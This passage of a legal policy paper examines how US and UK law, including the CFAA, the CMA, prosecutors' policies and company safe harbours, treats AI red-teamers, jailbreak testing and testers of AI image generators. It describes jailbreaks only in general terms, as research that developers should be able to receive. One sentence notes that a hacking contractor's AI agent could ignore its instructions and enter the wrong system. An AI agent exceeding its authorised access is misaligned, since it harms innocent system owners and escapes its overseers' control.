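Section 10 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 (CMA), the main UK anti-hacking law, works in a similar way. It preserves search powers and any other legislation that authorises or requires conduct the Act would otherwise prohibit. Parliament added the reference to other legislation in 2015, while the campaign group Privacy International was challenging hacking by GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The group complained that the government had changed the law mid-case, but the government replied that it was only clarifying it.

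Police normally need an equipment interference warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to hack. An officer applies to the head of the force, who can issue a warrant if the hacking is necessary, usually to prevent or detect serious crime, and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner must approve the warrant before it takes effect. In an urgent case, the force can start hacking before approval, but the commissioner must decide within three working days.

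Under the 2016 Act, the police can also act through other people whose assistance they require, and the warrant makes those people's conduct lawful. A company that operates a hacking tool for a police force under a warrant would therefore be protected in Britain, but its protection in the United States is less certain.

Section 10 also prevents a computer's owner from making police access unlawful by announcing that police officers are unwelcome. Without this rule, the owner of a criminal forum could ban officers in its terms of membership and then accuse any who joined of hacking. An equivalent rule for AI testers would stop a developer from turning a test into a hacking offence merely by banning researchers in its terms of service.

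### The Playpen warrant

The FBI's Playpen operation shows how much depends on the warrant. Playpen was a website for sharing child sexual abuse material. Its users reached it through Tor, a network that hides where visitors connect from, so the FBI could not identify them just by seizing the server. In February 2015 the FBI took over the site, moved it to a government facility in Virginia and kept it running for about two weeks.

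A magistrate judge in Virginia issued a warrant that let the FBI send code to the computer of anyone who logged in. The code made the computer report its internet address and a few other identifying details. Agents could then use the address to ask an internet provider for the customer's name, and apply for an ordinary warrant to search the home. The code reached more than 8,000 computers in about 120 countries. The FBI later credited the investigation with at least 350 arrests in the United States and with identifying or rescuing 55 American children. But for those two weeks, users could keep sharing abuse images through a site the government was running.

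Defendants challenged the warrant under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which at the time generally let magistrate judges authorise searches only within their own districts. Most of the computers were far from Virginia. The government compared its code to a tracking device that agents attach to a car inside the district and follow elsewhere, arguing that each user had in a sense visited the Virginia server. Some trial judges rejected the comparison and excluded the evidence.

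Eleven federal appeals courts considered the warrant. Several found that the magistrate judge had exceeded her authority, but all eleven allowed the evidence because the agents had relied on the warrant in good faith. These rulings settled only whether prosecutors could use the evidence. If the warrant was invalid outside Virginia, any hacking outside the state was arguably not "lawfully authorized" and so not covered by section 1030(f). The courts did not have to decide this because the agents were not on trial. An AI tester might be prosecuted, so a permit scheme should say explicitly that testers can rely on a permit even if the official who granted it had no power to do so.

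Since December 1, 2016, an amendment to Rule 41 has let magistrate judges authorise remote searches outside their districts in two situations: when someone has used technology to conceal a computer's location, and when an investigation involves hacked computers in five or more districts. Investigators still need probable cause. Senator Ron Wyden and others feared the change would allow mass hacking and tried to block it, but Congress let it take effect.

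In 2021 the FBI used the new rule to remove back doors that hackers had left on hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers. It did not ask the owners first, though it tried to notify them afterwards. Entering victims' computers to protect them is closer to what security researchers want to do than the Playpen search was, but the FBI still needed a judge's approval first.

### Companies that hack for the government

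On August 12, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum creating a programme for private companies to hack foreign criminal groups. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) allows two types of operation. In a surveillance operation, a company collects information by secretly entering a computer system without the owner's permission. In an effects operation, it disrupts, manipulates or destroys systems or data.

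A company must first pass vetting and sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. The departments can require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks the contract. Each department appoints one of the programme's two directors. The directors must review every proposed operation, and the company cannot act until they give it written approval and directions.

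Suppose a ransomware gang rents part of a server in Rotterdam that also stores a dental practice's appointment book. An American company could propose copying the gang's files and then wiping them. The directors would have to consult each other, and the programme's procedures would have to prevent the operation from conflicting with other agencies' work. The directors could not approve the operation if it was likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. If the company discovered during the operation that it had mistakenly accessed an American's computer, it would have to stop, follow procedures for limiting the intrusion and tell the government immediately.

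The memorandum has no equivalent of Canada's duty to notify, so it would not require anyone to tell the dentist if the company accidentally wiped the appointment book. The directors must report on the programme every year, but only to two White House officials, and the memorandum does not require them to publish anything.

*Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the arrangement as contractor support for government operations and distinguishes it from "hack back", in which a company breaks into its attackers' computers on its own initiative. The arrangement is still a considerable change because, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard?* (2026), defence contractors have supplied hacking tools, but only uniformed military personnel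 have used them against adversaries.

### Why the memorandum is not a safe harbour

A president cannot amend the CFAA by memorandum, and this memorandum requires the programme to comply with the Act. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's Cybersecurity Unit, made the same point in a discussion that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) summarises. The companies' protection therefore depends on section 1030(f). The memorandum closely follows that section's language, describing the programme as part of federal law enforcement's "lawful investigatory, protective, or intelligence operations".

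Cooper and Chertoff point out that no court has directly decided whether section 1030(f) covers private companies working for an agency. A company has a reasonable argument that it is covered when it carries out written instructions, because an agency can act only through people, and it should not matter much whether they are employees or contractors. The argument gets weaker as the company uses more of its own judgment. Bailey says that companies are protected only if they follow the government's directions with no discretion.

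Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?* (2026) says the memorandum purports to give companies immunity from federal prosecution. That seems to overstate the protection, since the text disclaims any right that a company could enforce against the government. The Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute a company for doing what the department told it to do, but this is closer to a non-prosecution policy than an immunity. *Policy Pulse* adds that the next president could rescind the memorandum on their first day.

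Civil claims are a bigger worry. If the company in the example wiped the appointment book, the dentist could argue that the government had approved only an attack on the gang's files, and that section 1030(f) did not cover wiping the book. Crowell & Moring warn of claims under the CFAA, tort law and intellectual property law when an operation disrupts an innocent party's systems. Contractors can sometimes share the government's immunity from state tort claims, but Cooper and Chertoff note that, under a recent Supreme Court decision involving the contractor Fluor, this immunity does not cover conduct the government did not specifically order or authorise.

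Section 1030(f) also provides no exemption from state or foreign hacking laws. A company that broke into a server in London could commit an offence under the CMA, because section 10 covers authority from British legislation, not from an American president. Even governments have limited protection abroad. WilmerHale cite a recent UK Supreme Court ruling, *Kingdom of Bahrain v. Shehabi*, that foreign states have no immunity from tort claims for hacking people in the UK.

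Companies that use AI agents also risk losing their protection when they need it because, as Cooper and Chertoff observe, an agent that ignores its instructions and enters the wrong system is by definition acting outside the government's supervision.

Prosecutions could also expose a company's methods. In one Playpen case, a judge excluded the evidence because the FBI would not let the defence examine its code, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2017. Crowell & Moring expect defendants to demand to examine companies' tools too.

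In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026) argues that executives of companies large enough to make a difference are unlikely to take part because the risks are so ill-defined. The government had until October 11 to write the operating procedures, which could settle some of these questions. Four days after that deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that officials were still trying to fill the programme's leadership posts and had not resolved how to pay or protect the companies.

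### Testers who work for a government institute

The memorandum does not mention AI testing or good-faith security research. *Policy Pulse* objects that the government has created a licensed route for offensive hacking while defensive researchers still depend on prosecutors' discretion, and uses this contrast to argue for a statutory safe harbour. Its publisher, Disclose.io, campaigns for one. The contrast is real, but the licensed companies' legal position is also fairly weak.

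| Question | CFAA section 1030(f) | CMA section 10 with a warrant | August 2026 programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Law enforcement and federal intelligence agencies; unclear for contractors | Police and people whose help they require | Vetted US companies under contract |
| For what purpose? | Investigation, protection or intelligence | Usually preventing or detecting serious crime | Spying on or disrupting foreign criminal groups |
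| Which laws does it lift? | The CFAA | The CMA, and other laws for conduct within the warrant | None by itself; it relies on section 1030(f) |
| What stays forbidden? | Hacking without separate legal authority | Anything outside the warrant | Operations likely to kill or seriously injure, or to amount to a use of force; anything outside the written approval |
| Who checks? | Usually a judge, before the search | A Judicial Commissioner beforehand; IPCO inspects | Two directors from the departments that run it |

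A tester under contract to a government AI institute would probably not qualify for the police exemptions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Neither is a law enforcement or intelligence agency, so section 1030(f) probably does not cover the US center, and the UK institute cannot obtain an equipment interference warrant.

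The contractor's main advantage is that developers often agree to an institute's tests. Two testers might both try to make a chatbot reveal another customer's file. The first works for an institute to which the developer has given access for this purpose. She has the owner's authorisation and needs no exemption, provided she stays within the agreement. The second works alone and has to hope that a court would extend *Van Buren* to what he did. If the developer had not agreed to the institute's test, the two would be in much the same position under the CFAA, though prosecutors would probably be more reluctant to charge the first. The developer's agreement also does not permit her to enter anyone else's computer.

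Working for the government can also bring new restrictions. Bailey notes that companies lose some of their legal powers when they act as the government's proxy, because those powers exist to let private companies protect themselves, not to help the government avoid the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. If a contractor searched customers' conversations at an institute's request, a court might treat that as a government search. An academic doing the same thing independently would not face that problem, although other privacy laws could still apply.

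Hiring testers through the FBI would not help much either. Section 1030(f) requires a separate legal basis, and a search warrant requires probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime or something connected with one. A tester who wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon usually has no crime to investigate, so testers would need their own permit, based on the value and safety of the test.

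Britain could create such a permit without amending the CMA, because section 10 already appears to recognise any legislation that authorises the conduct. In the United States, Congress would probably have to amend the CFAA, since section 1030(f) exempts only the activities of public agencies.

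## Promises not to sue or prosecute: the Justice Department's policy and company safe harbours

Congress has not amended the CFAA to protect AI testers, so testers in the United States mostly rely on promises. The Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers with hacking, and some companies have promised not to sue them. Promises are much easier to obtain than a statute, but each one covers only the party that made it.

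### The Justice Department's charging policy

On May 19, 2022, the Department of Justice for the first time directed federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over good-faith security research. The department's *9-48.000*, a section of its manual for prosecutors, takes its definition of such research from the Register of Copyrights. Researchers must access a computer "solely" to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must design the work to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn primarily to make that type of device or service, or its users, safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owners does not qualify.

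Under the Justice Department's policy, prosecutors should decline a case if the available evidence shows that the conduct was good-faith security research and that the person intended it to be. A tester therefore has good reason to keep a written plan and a log of prompts, which a lawyer could show to a prosecutor before any charge.

Individual prosecutors cannot easily ignore the policy. They must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge. If that section advises against the charge, they must tell the Deputy Attorney General, the department's second-ranking official, and in some cases get that official's approval.

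The policy's limits on charges for exceeding authorised access probably help AI testers more than its research clause does. The department will not bring such a charge merely because someone broke the terms of a web service that anyone can sign up for. One of its examples is creating fictional accounts on hiring websites, which is what the academics in *Sandvig* planned to do. The policy allows the charge only if the computer's code or configuration, and not just a contract, separates one area from another, and the defendant knowingly entered a forbidden area. A tester who sends a jailbreak from an ordinary account does not meet those conditions, whatever the purpose of the test.

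This protection mostly ends once a tester receives and understands an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter from the developer. The department will treat any later access as unauthorised, much as the Ninth Circuit did in *Power Ventures*. It may also charge people who get into another user's account. In both situations the tester must rely on the research clause, which covers only security research.

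### Safety tests that are not about security

Suppose two researchers test a bank's loan chatbot, one to see whether it reveals other customers' details and the other to see whether it offers worse terms to people with foreign-sounding names. The bank's lawyers write to tell them to stop, but both carry on. The first researcher can still rely on the research clause, but the second probably can't, because discrimination is not a security flaw in the usual sense, even though the second test may be less intrusive.

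Jailbreaks are harder to classify. Companies often treat them separately from security flaws, although getting past a safeguard sounds like exploiting a flaw. OpenAI, for example, asks people to report jailbreaks through its channels for AI safety issues and excludes them from its policy on assigning public reference numbers to security vulnerabilities. A prosecutor could also treat jailbreaks as separate from security flaws.

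To close this gap, HackerOne asked the department in its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) to protect good-faith testing for bias, toxic content, misinformation and other harms unrelated to security. Under the proposal, the department could still have prosecuted extortion and the removal of large volumes of data.

The department seemed sympathetic. Nicole Argentieri, then head of its Criminal Division, called AI red-teaming essential in a 2024 speech (*Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*) and said it could also help prevent discrimination. She announced that her staff were revising the department's 2017 advice on vulnerability disclosure to cover AI systems, and would listen to researchers' concerns about criminal law. But in an October 2025 letter to the White House's science office (*Regulatory Reform on Artificial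 Intelligence*), HackerOne complained that the charging policy still did not explicitly cover this kind of research and that nobody had acted to extend it.

The gap seems narrower than HackerOne's letters suggest. The department's position on terms of service already protects most people who test for bias or toxic content through a valid account. The researchers who need a wider policy are mainly those who keep testing after a personal warning or access data that the developer has closed off.

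### What the prosecutors' promise leaves out

The policy covers only CFAA charges by federal prosecutors. A state prosecutor could charge the same conduct under a state hacking law, and a federal prosecutor could charge it under a different statute, such as the laws against CSAM. The policy also has no effect on civil suits, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out. A developer could sue a researcher whom the department had declined to prosecute.

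The policy also doesn't create any right that a defendant can enforce in court. If a prosecutor mistakenly charged a good-faith researcher, the researcher could not get the charge dismissed just by showing that it broke the policy. British police drivers on emergency calls are in a similar position under the CPS's policy.

The department can also withdraw the policy. *Policy Pulse* reported that the department was keeping it as of April 2026, but has warned that a future administration could rescind it. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, so a test that the policy protects today could lead to a charge under the next president.

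A sudden change may be unlikely, because the policy largely put existing practice into writing. When the Department of Justice announced it, the Deputy Attorney General said that the department had "never been interested in prosecuting good-faith computer security research as a crime". According to *Policy Pulse*, the policy came out of years of discussion between prosecutors and researchers, not a particular case. It may therefore have done more to reassure researchers than to change how prosecutors behave.

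### The 2024 proposal for two safe harbours

Company promises address lawsuits by the developer, which the Justice Department's charging policy does not cover. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily make two such promises.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone whose good-faith research follows its published rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, give up any DMCA claim for bypassing its technical protections, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

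Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would not restrict research merely because the results might hurt the company. It would also offer an access programme with independent review, an appeals process for suspended accounts, and reinstatement for researchers it had wrongly penalised.

Researchers would have duties in return. They would have to:

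- test only the systems that the company has put in scope;
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days;
- avoid disrupting systems, destroying data or making the service worse for other users;
- stop as soon as a flaw exposes someone else's data, report it immediately and delete every copy.

The last duty is strict. The tester who used a crossword clue to get customers' addresses out of a shop's chatbot could probably have justified taking three under a reasonableness test, but under these rules she would have to stop at the first. This protects customers well but makes it hard to show how often a leak occurs, which the shop would need to know to judge how urgent the problem is. A company could solve this by letting testers continue on dummy accounts.

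Both safe harbours would cover any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and misinformation. In 2024 most companies' promises were much narrower. Among the seven developers that Longpre and colleagues reviewed, Inflection and Midjourney offered no legal safe harbour. Meta's and Anthropic's covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Cohere permitted stress tests and adversarial attacks but, according to a summary published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, made no explicit legal promise.

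OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal. The exact scope remained ambiguous, but the change shows that companies can act quickly when they want to. About 350 researchers signed an open letter supporting the proposal, according to Longpre's talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*.

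### Judging the test instead of choosing the tester

In Canada, a minister must designate police officers before they may commit crimes undercover. Many AI companies have likewise chosen their outside testers in advance, through invitations or researcher access programmes. Longpre and colleagues object that companies often did not tell applicants they had been rejected, and that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to help people get in.

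The proposed legal safe harbour would instead be open to everyone, and a court would decide afterwards whether a researcher had kept to the rules. This idea comes from an earlier proposal by Abdo and colleagues (2022) to protect research on social media platforms. It would clearly help hobbyists, journalists and critics of a company, whom the company might never choose to protect.

Researchers, however, bear the risk of misreading the rules. Qualified immunity leaves officers with similar uncertainty, but a tester could read a company's rules beforehand and ask about anything unclear. The rules would also have to prevent the company from being the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider this the most important condition, because the company could otherwise withdraw its promise from anyone whose findings embarrass it.

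Protecting researchers' accounts needs a different approach, because a court can wait a year to decide whether a researcher acted properly, but the system that suspends accounts has to react within minutes or hours. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest two options for the technical safe harbour. Under the first, universities or nonprofits would vet researchers in advance and give them access keys that the company could trace, and each organisation would answer for any misuse of its keys. Meta has used the University of Michigan as an intermediary in this way for research on its social media data. Under the second, companies would keep suspending accounts but offer a transparent appeal, preferably with independent reviewers. Advance vetting brings back some of the problem of choosing testers, although the developer would no longer choose them.

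Many of the same people returned to the subject in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 34-author paper that provides legal wording for developers to adopt. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise the principle that a company should promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke its rules. This would in effect give researchers the benefit of the doubt, so a researcher who had lost her log, for example, would keep her protection unless the company had its own evidence against her.

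Separate company promises cannot fully protect researchers, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and a researcher may need to warn several developers, some of which have promised nothing. The 2025 paper proposes a standard report form and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company affected. Longpre and Appel also want researchers to be able to report flaws anonymously, which would give them some practical protection against developers without a safe harbour.

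### HackerOne's standard wording

HackerOne turned these ideas into a text that companies can adopt by changing a setting. Its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, released on January 20, 2026, commits a company to treating good-faith AI research as authorised. The company promises not to sue or report researchers, even if they bypass its technical protections, and gives them a limited exemption from conflicting terms of service. If someone else takes legal action against them, the company will say, if asked, that the research was in good faith.

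The definition of good faith largely follows the Justice Department's, but it covers testing for a "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so the researcher who tested the loan chatbot for discrimination would probably qualify. However, researchers must use their findings primarily to promote the security or safety of the system or "those who use" it. If an employer screens job applications with an AI model, the user is the employer, so a company might argue that a study of unfairness to applicants falls outside the definition.

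Under the statement, researchers may lose their protection for conduct such as withholding findings until the company pays, causing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, or copying the system to build a competitor. The last example would presumably exclude a company like Pathway Medical if it extracted a rival's hidden instructions to improve its own product. The safe harbour applies only to research that the tester reports to the company while its programme is active, so someone who took a jailbreak straight to a newspaper could not rely on it.

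HackerOne tells companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith. If a company and a researcher disagree, they should look to common best practice, and the company may not remove the protection retroactively. This addresses the main complaint about Meta's and Anthropic's 2024 policies. But the guidance appears on HackerOne's explanatory page, not in the statement itself, and it names no arbitrator, so a serious dispute would still end up in court.

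It is hard to tell how many companies have adopted the safe harbour. HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the text, and the announcement mentions Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs only as HackerOne customers. HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary security research applies by default to new programmes, but companies must opt in to the AI version. Testers can check whether a company has done so by looking for a badge on its programme page.

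The statement also contains no explicit promise about accounts, so it does not amount to a technical safe harbour.

Governments have encouraged similar wording. In July 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan issued voluntary guidance for software makers, according to *Policy Pulse*. They advised companies to assure researchers that good-faith work is authorised under anti-hacking laws, and to avoid confidentiality agreements that stop researchers from ever publishing. Their model clause protects people who make a "good-faith effort to comply" with the rules, so a researcher should not lose all protection over a minor slip.

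### The leading developers' own programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept closer control of outside testing than HackerOne's model requires. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) describes how OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and assigns them to particular tests. Some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year.

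OpenAI has since become somewhat more open. In March 2026 it launched a public programme that rewards people for reporting abuse and safety risks, even if these are not security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It is more careful with biology, where people who want to test its safeguards against misuse must apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and those it accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement. It makes sense to keep methods of getting dangerous instructions out of a model secret, but the agreement could also keep the public from learning how well the safeguards work.

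Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws. This condition makes the policy least reassuring when researchers cannot tell whether a test is lawful, which is often when they want a safe harbour. Johnson reports that researchers may do only the minimum needed to prove that a flaw exists and must not disclose it to anyone else without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

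Google's reward programme for AI flaws, which began in October 2025, excluded jailbreaks, and Google asked users to report them through the feedback tools in its products. A reward programme differs from a safe harbour because it sets out which findings the company will pay for, and a researcher who looks for something else may still be breaking the terms of service.

The European Union has gone further with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary but helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The code's safety and security chapter covers models that pose systemic risks. It commits signatories to giving an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models and, in many cases, to versions with the fewest safeguards.

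Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing the results. The evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. These terms amount to both safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed, with a shorter wait before publication.

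The main restriction is that companies select the evaluators, using criteria they publish. The promise therefore appears to cover people with approved access but not a student who signs up for an ordinary account.

| Question | Justice Department policy | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's safe harbour | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Good-faith security researchers | Anyone who follows the company's rules | Anyone who tests an adopter's AI system in good faith and reports the results | Outside evaluators whom a signatory selects |
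| For what purpose? | Finding or fixing security flaws | Finding any flaw, including outputs that the usage policy forbids | Finding flaws, vulnerabilities or unintended outcomes | Assessing systemic risks after release |
| Which laws does it lift? | None; federal prosecutors should decline CFAA charges | The company's own CFAA, DMCA and contract claims | The company's own legal claims | The company's own legal claims; it also bars technical retaliation |
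| What stays forbidden? | Extortion, and research not designed to avoid harm | Breaching privacy, disrupting systems, publishing too early | Extortion, unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, copying the system to compete | Disrupting the service, misusing user data, endangering the public, making threats |
| Who checks? | The department's computer crime section | Courts; independent reviewers for accounts | The company and the researcher, then a court | The company at first; the EU's AI Office oversees signatories |

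### What a company can and cannot waive

Suppose an airline has adopted HackerOne's safe harbour, and its chatbot runs on a model rented from an AI developer. A tester gets the chatbot to reveal a passenger's passport number and to reproduce a chapter of a copyrighted guidebook. She reports both flaws the same day.

The airline can give up its own claims for breach of contract and unauthorised access to its computers. It can also authorise the test in advance, which protects the tester more than a promise not to sue. A company's permission generally gives no protection from criminal charges, but hacking is a partial exception. The CFAA punishes access without authorisation, so prosecutors have difficulty proving an offence if the owner authorised the access beforehand. If the company only promises not to sue, the access remains unauthorised. Testers therefore have reason to check that a safe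 harbour includes the word "authorised", as HackerOne's text does.

But the airline's promise binds only the airline, and HackerOne's statement includes a warning that it does not bind third parties. The model's developer could still object that the tester broke its terms. The passenger might have a privacy claim, and the guidebook's publisher a copyright claim. The airline could only help the tester explain that she had acted in good faith.

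GitHub, the code-hosting company, partly solves this problem by getting other affected companies to commit not to take legal action against a researcher before it passes them details of the researcher's report. It shares the researcher's identity only with the researcher's written permission. Getting a commitment works when the other party is a company that wants the information, but GitHub could hardly negotiate with thousands of customers whose data had leaked.

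A company cannot authorise a crime that does not depend on its consent, such as making CSAM. Online services in the United States generally have to report apparent CSAM they discover, so a company might have to report a researcher even after promising not to.

### Attackers who pose as researchers

Developers have reason to hesitate, because if claiming to be a researcher protected people from bans and lawsuits, criminals would claim it too. AI testers have no equivalent of a police officer's identity card, or of the laws in many countries against impersonating an officer, and a request for bomb-making instructions looks the same whoever sends it.

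The objection has little force against a legal safe harbour. An attacker who sold a jailbreak or used it to hurt someone would break the rules and lose the protection, and the company could sue as before. The Justice Department likewise says that under its own policy, calling something research is not a "free pass" for bad faith. Terms of service are also unlikely to deter criminals much. As Longpre and colleagues argue, strict terms can deter careful researchers from studying weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting.

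The worry about impostors is more serious for accounts, because judging conduct afterwards does not help if an impostor has already obtained a working recipe for a pathogen. However, the technical safe harbour only limits the penalties for trying to get past a company's safeguards, and does not require the company to switch them off for researchers. An impostor would therefore gain more attempts before losing the account. This advantage is modest, because people can often open another account anyway, but even an unskilled attacker might succeed by chance with enough attempts.

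One of the two options for protecting accounts is an appeals process, which lets the company suspend a suspicious account first and hear the explanation later. Someone posing as a researcher gains almost nothing, but a genuine researcher loses some time. The other option, vetting by a university, lets a researcher work without interruption, but someone has to check identities and the university may refuse to sponsor outsiders.

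The best choice probably depends on what the test could reveal. For tests of bias, misinformation or copied artwork, a false claim to be a researcher does little damage, and a quick appeal should be enough. For tests involving pathogens, checking people beforehand, as OpenAI does, seems justified, provided somebody other than the developer can review a refusal.

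## Britain's defence for authorised testers of AI image generators

Only the state can make it lawful for a tester to create child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and Britain has started to do so. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets ministers authorise people to test whether AI systems can produce CSAM and certain other illegal sexual material, and give them a defence if a test produces any. Of the enacted laws on AI testing, this is probably the closest to the schemes that let undercover officers commit crimes with prior approval. The defence will exist only once ministers make regulations, and they appear not to have made any by early December 2026.

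### How a test becomes an offence

English law calls a computer-made image that looks like a photograph a "pseudo-photograph". Making an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child is an offence under the Protection of Children Act 1978, with the same ten-year maximum sentence as making a real photograph of that kind.

Suppose an engineer at an image-generation company tests a new safety filter by typing in a request it should block. If the filter fails, an illegal image appears on her screen, and she has arguably made it.

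The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, said that testers risked committing an offence even if they created such images inadvertently (IWF (2025)). That may slightly overstate the risk. In *R v Smith and Jayson* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that the act of making must be deliberate, and that the person must know the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child. Someone who asks for a beach scene and gets such an image has probably not committed the offence of making it. But the engineer asked for one, and the more reason she had to suspect the filter would fail, the harder it would be for her to say she did not expect to get it, so the tests most worth running carry the greatest legal risk.

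A tester could try the defence that police forensic examiners rely on, which is open to anyone who can prove that making the image was necessary for preventing, detecting or investigating crime. Checking a filter does help prevent crime. A prosecutor might reply that she didn't need to request an illegal image, because she could have checked separately whether the model would produce adult pornography and realistic pictures of children. Those checks would show that the model might be able to combine the two, but not whether the filter would stop it.

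Few company lawyers would want their staff to risk prosecution while it is unclear how a court would decide. As a Home Office minister, Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked" from such testing or faced significant legal risk. Two weeks later, he told the House of Lords that testers could be prosecuted for illegal images they created, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

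The government presented the defence as a response to a growing problem. Its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) highlighted a rise in the Internet Watch Foundation's reports of AI-generated CSAM, from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report is a web page, which can hold many images. The number of individual images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, though more of them were in the most serious category. IWF (2026) later found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025.

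### What section 111 lets ministers do

Section 111 lets a Secretary of State make regulations that provide defences for people the Secretary of State has authorised to carry out "technology testing activities". A tester therefore needs both regulations that create the defence and a personal or organisational authorisation.

The activities must be part of a test or connected with one, and the test must have one of two purposes. The first is to investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, which would cover examining a model that offenders have trained on abuse images and are selling to each other. The second is to find out whether a technology can be used to create such material, which would cover the engineer's check on an ordinary commercial product.

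The phrase "in connection with" should also cover necessary side tasks, such as storing an image long enough for a colleague to confirm what it shows, but it might not cover every useful safety test. For example, a social media company might need to generate abuse images with AI to test whether its upload scanner recognises them. The scanner cannot create images, so testing it seems to fall outside both purposes.

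Section 112 lists the offences to which regulations can provide a defence. There are twelve entries for England and Wales, and similar lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland. They cover:

- making, showing or possessing indecent images of children, including drawings and other non-photographic images;
- possessing extreme pornography, or pornography that shows strangulation;
- creating or sharing intimate images of adults without consent;
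- possessing a "paedophile manual", which is any item containing advice on sexually abusing children;
- publishing obscene articles, and sending indecent messages over a public network.

The last two groups matter for chatbots, whose text alone can be illegal. The original bill would have allowed tests only for child abuse images. Hanson explained that the government had widened it to cover other material, including advice on grooming children, extreme pornography and intimate images.

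Regulations can set conditions on an authorisation or let the minister set them. They can also allow the minister to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and require testers to pay fees that recover the government's costs. Fees might matter to a university researcher, though hardly to a large developer. The Act refers to "persons", so a lone academic could in principle apply, but the government has mostly talked about AI developers and child protection charities.

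Regulations can also create new offences for breaking the conditions, punishable only by a fine. These offences could protect testers from more serious charges. Suppose a charity's analyst runs an authorised test and deletes the images two days later than her conditions require. If the only sanction were losing her defence, she could face the same charge as someone who makes abuse images for pleasure. A fine would punish the lapse without treating her as a sex offender. For this to work, the regulations would have to say which breaches remove the defence and which lead only to a fine.

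They would also need to cover the suspension of a tester's authorisation. A tester whose authorisation ends may still have illegal images on her computer, and deleting them at once could destroy evidence that the developer needs to fix the model. A short period for handing over or deleting the material would solve this.

### Why the details are left to regulations

The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but only certain provisions came into force on June 29, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces. Sections 111 and 112 were among them, so ministers can now make regulations, but a tester who generated an illegal image today would apparently have no more protection than before.

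The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* says the Act leaves so much out because AI is changing quickly, the conditions are likely to be technical, and the organisations that need to test will change over time. If each change needed a new Act, some testing might have to stop while Parliament debated it. The memorandum also says ministers need to work out the requirements in detail because the underlying offences are so serious.

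These are reasonable arguments for leaving out technical rules, such as how testers must encrypt images, but they are less persuasive for leaving out basic safeguards. Section 111 does not require the minister to publish a list of authorised testers, report on what they do or give reasons for refusing an applicant. It sets no time limit on an authorisation and provides no right of appeal. Canada's criminal code also lets a minister designate undercover officers, but it requires an annual public report and a civilian body that can review what police officers do.

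Parliament will have some control, because both Houses must approve the regulations before they take effect. But they will not vote on individual authorisations, which the memorandum compares to a contractual or regulatory process. Under the original bill, the regulations would have specified any outside testers, so Parliament would have had a say in who they were. The new arrangement is faster, but it gives the minister more freedom to favour some testers over others.

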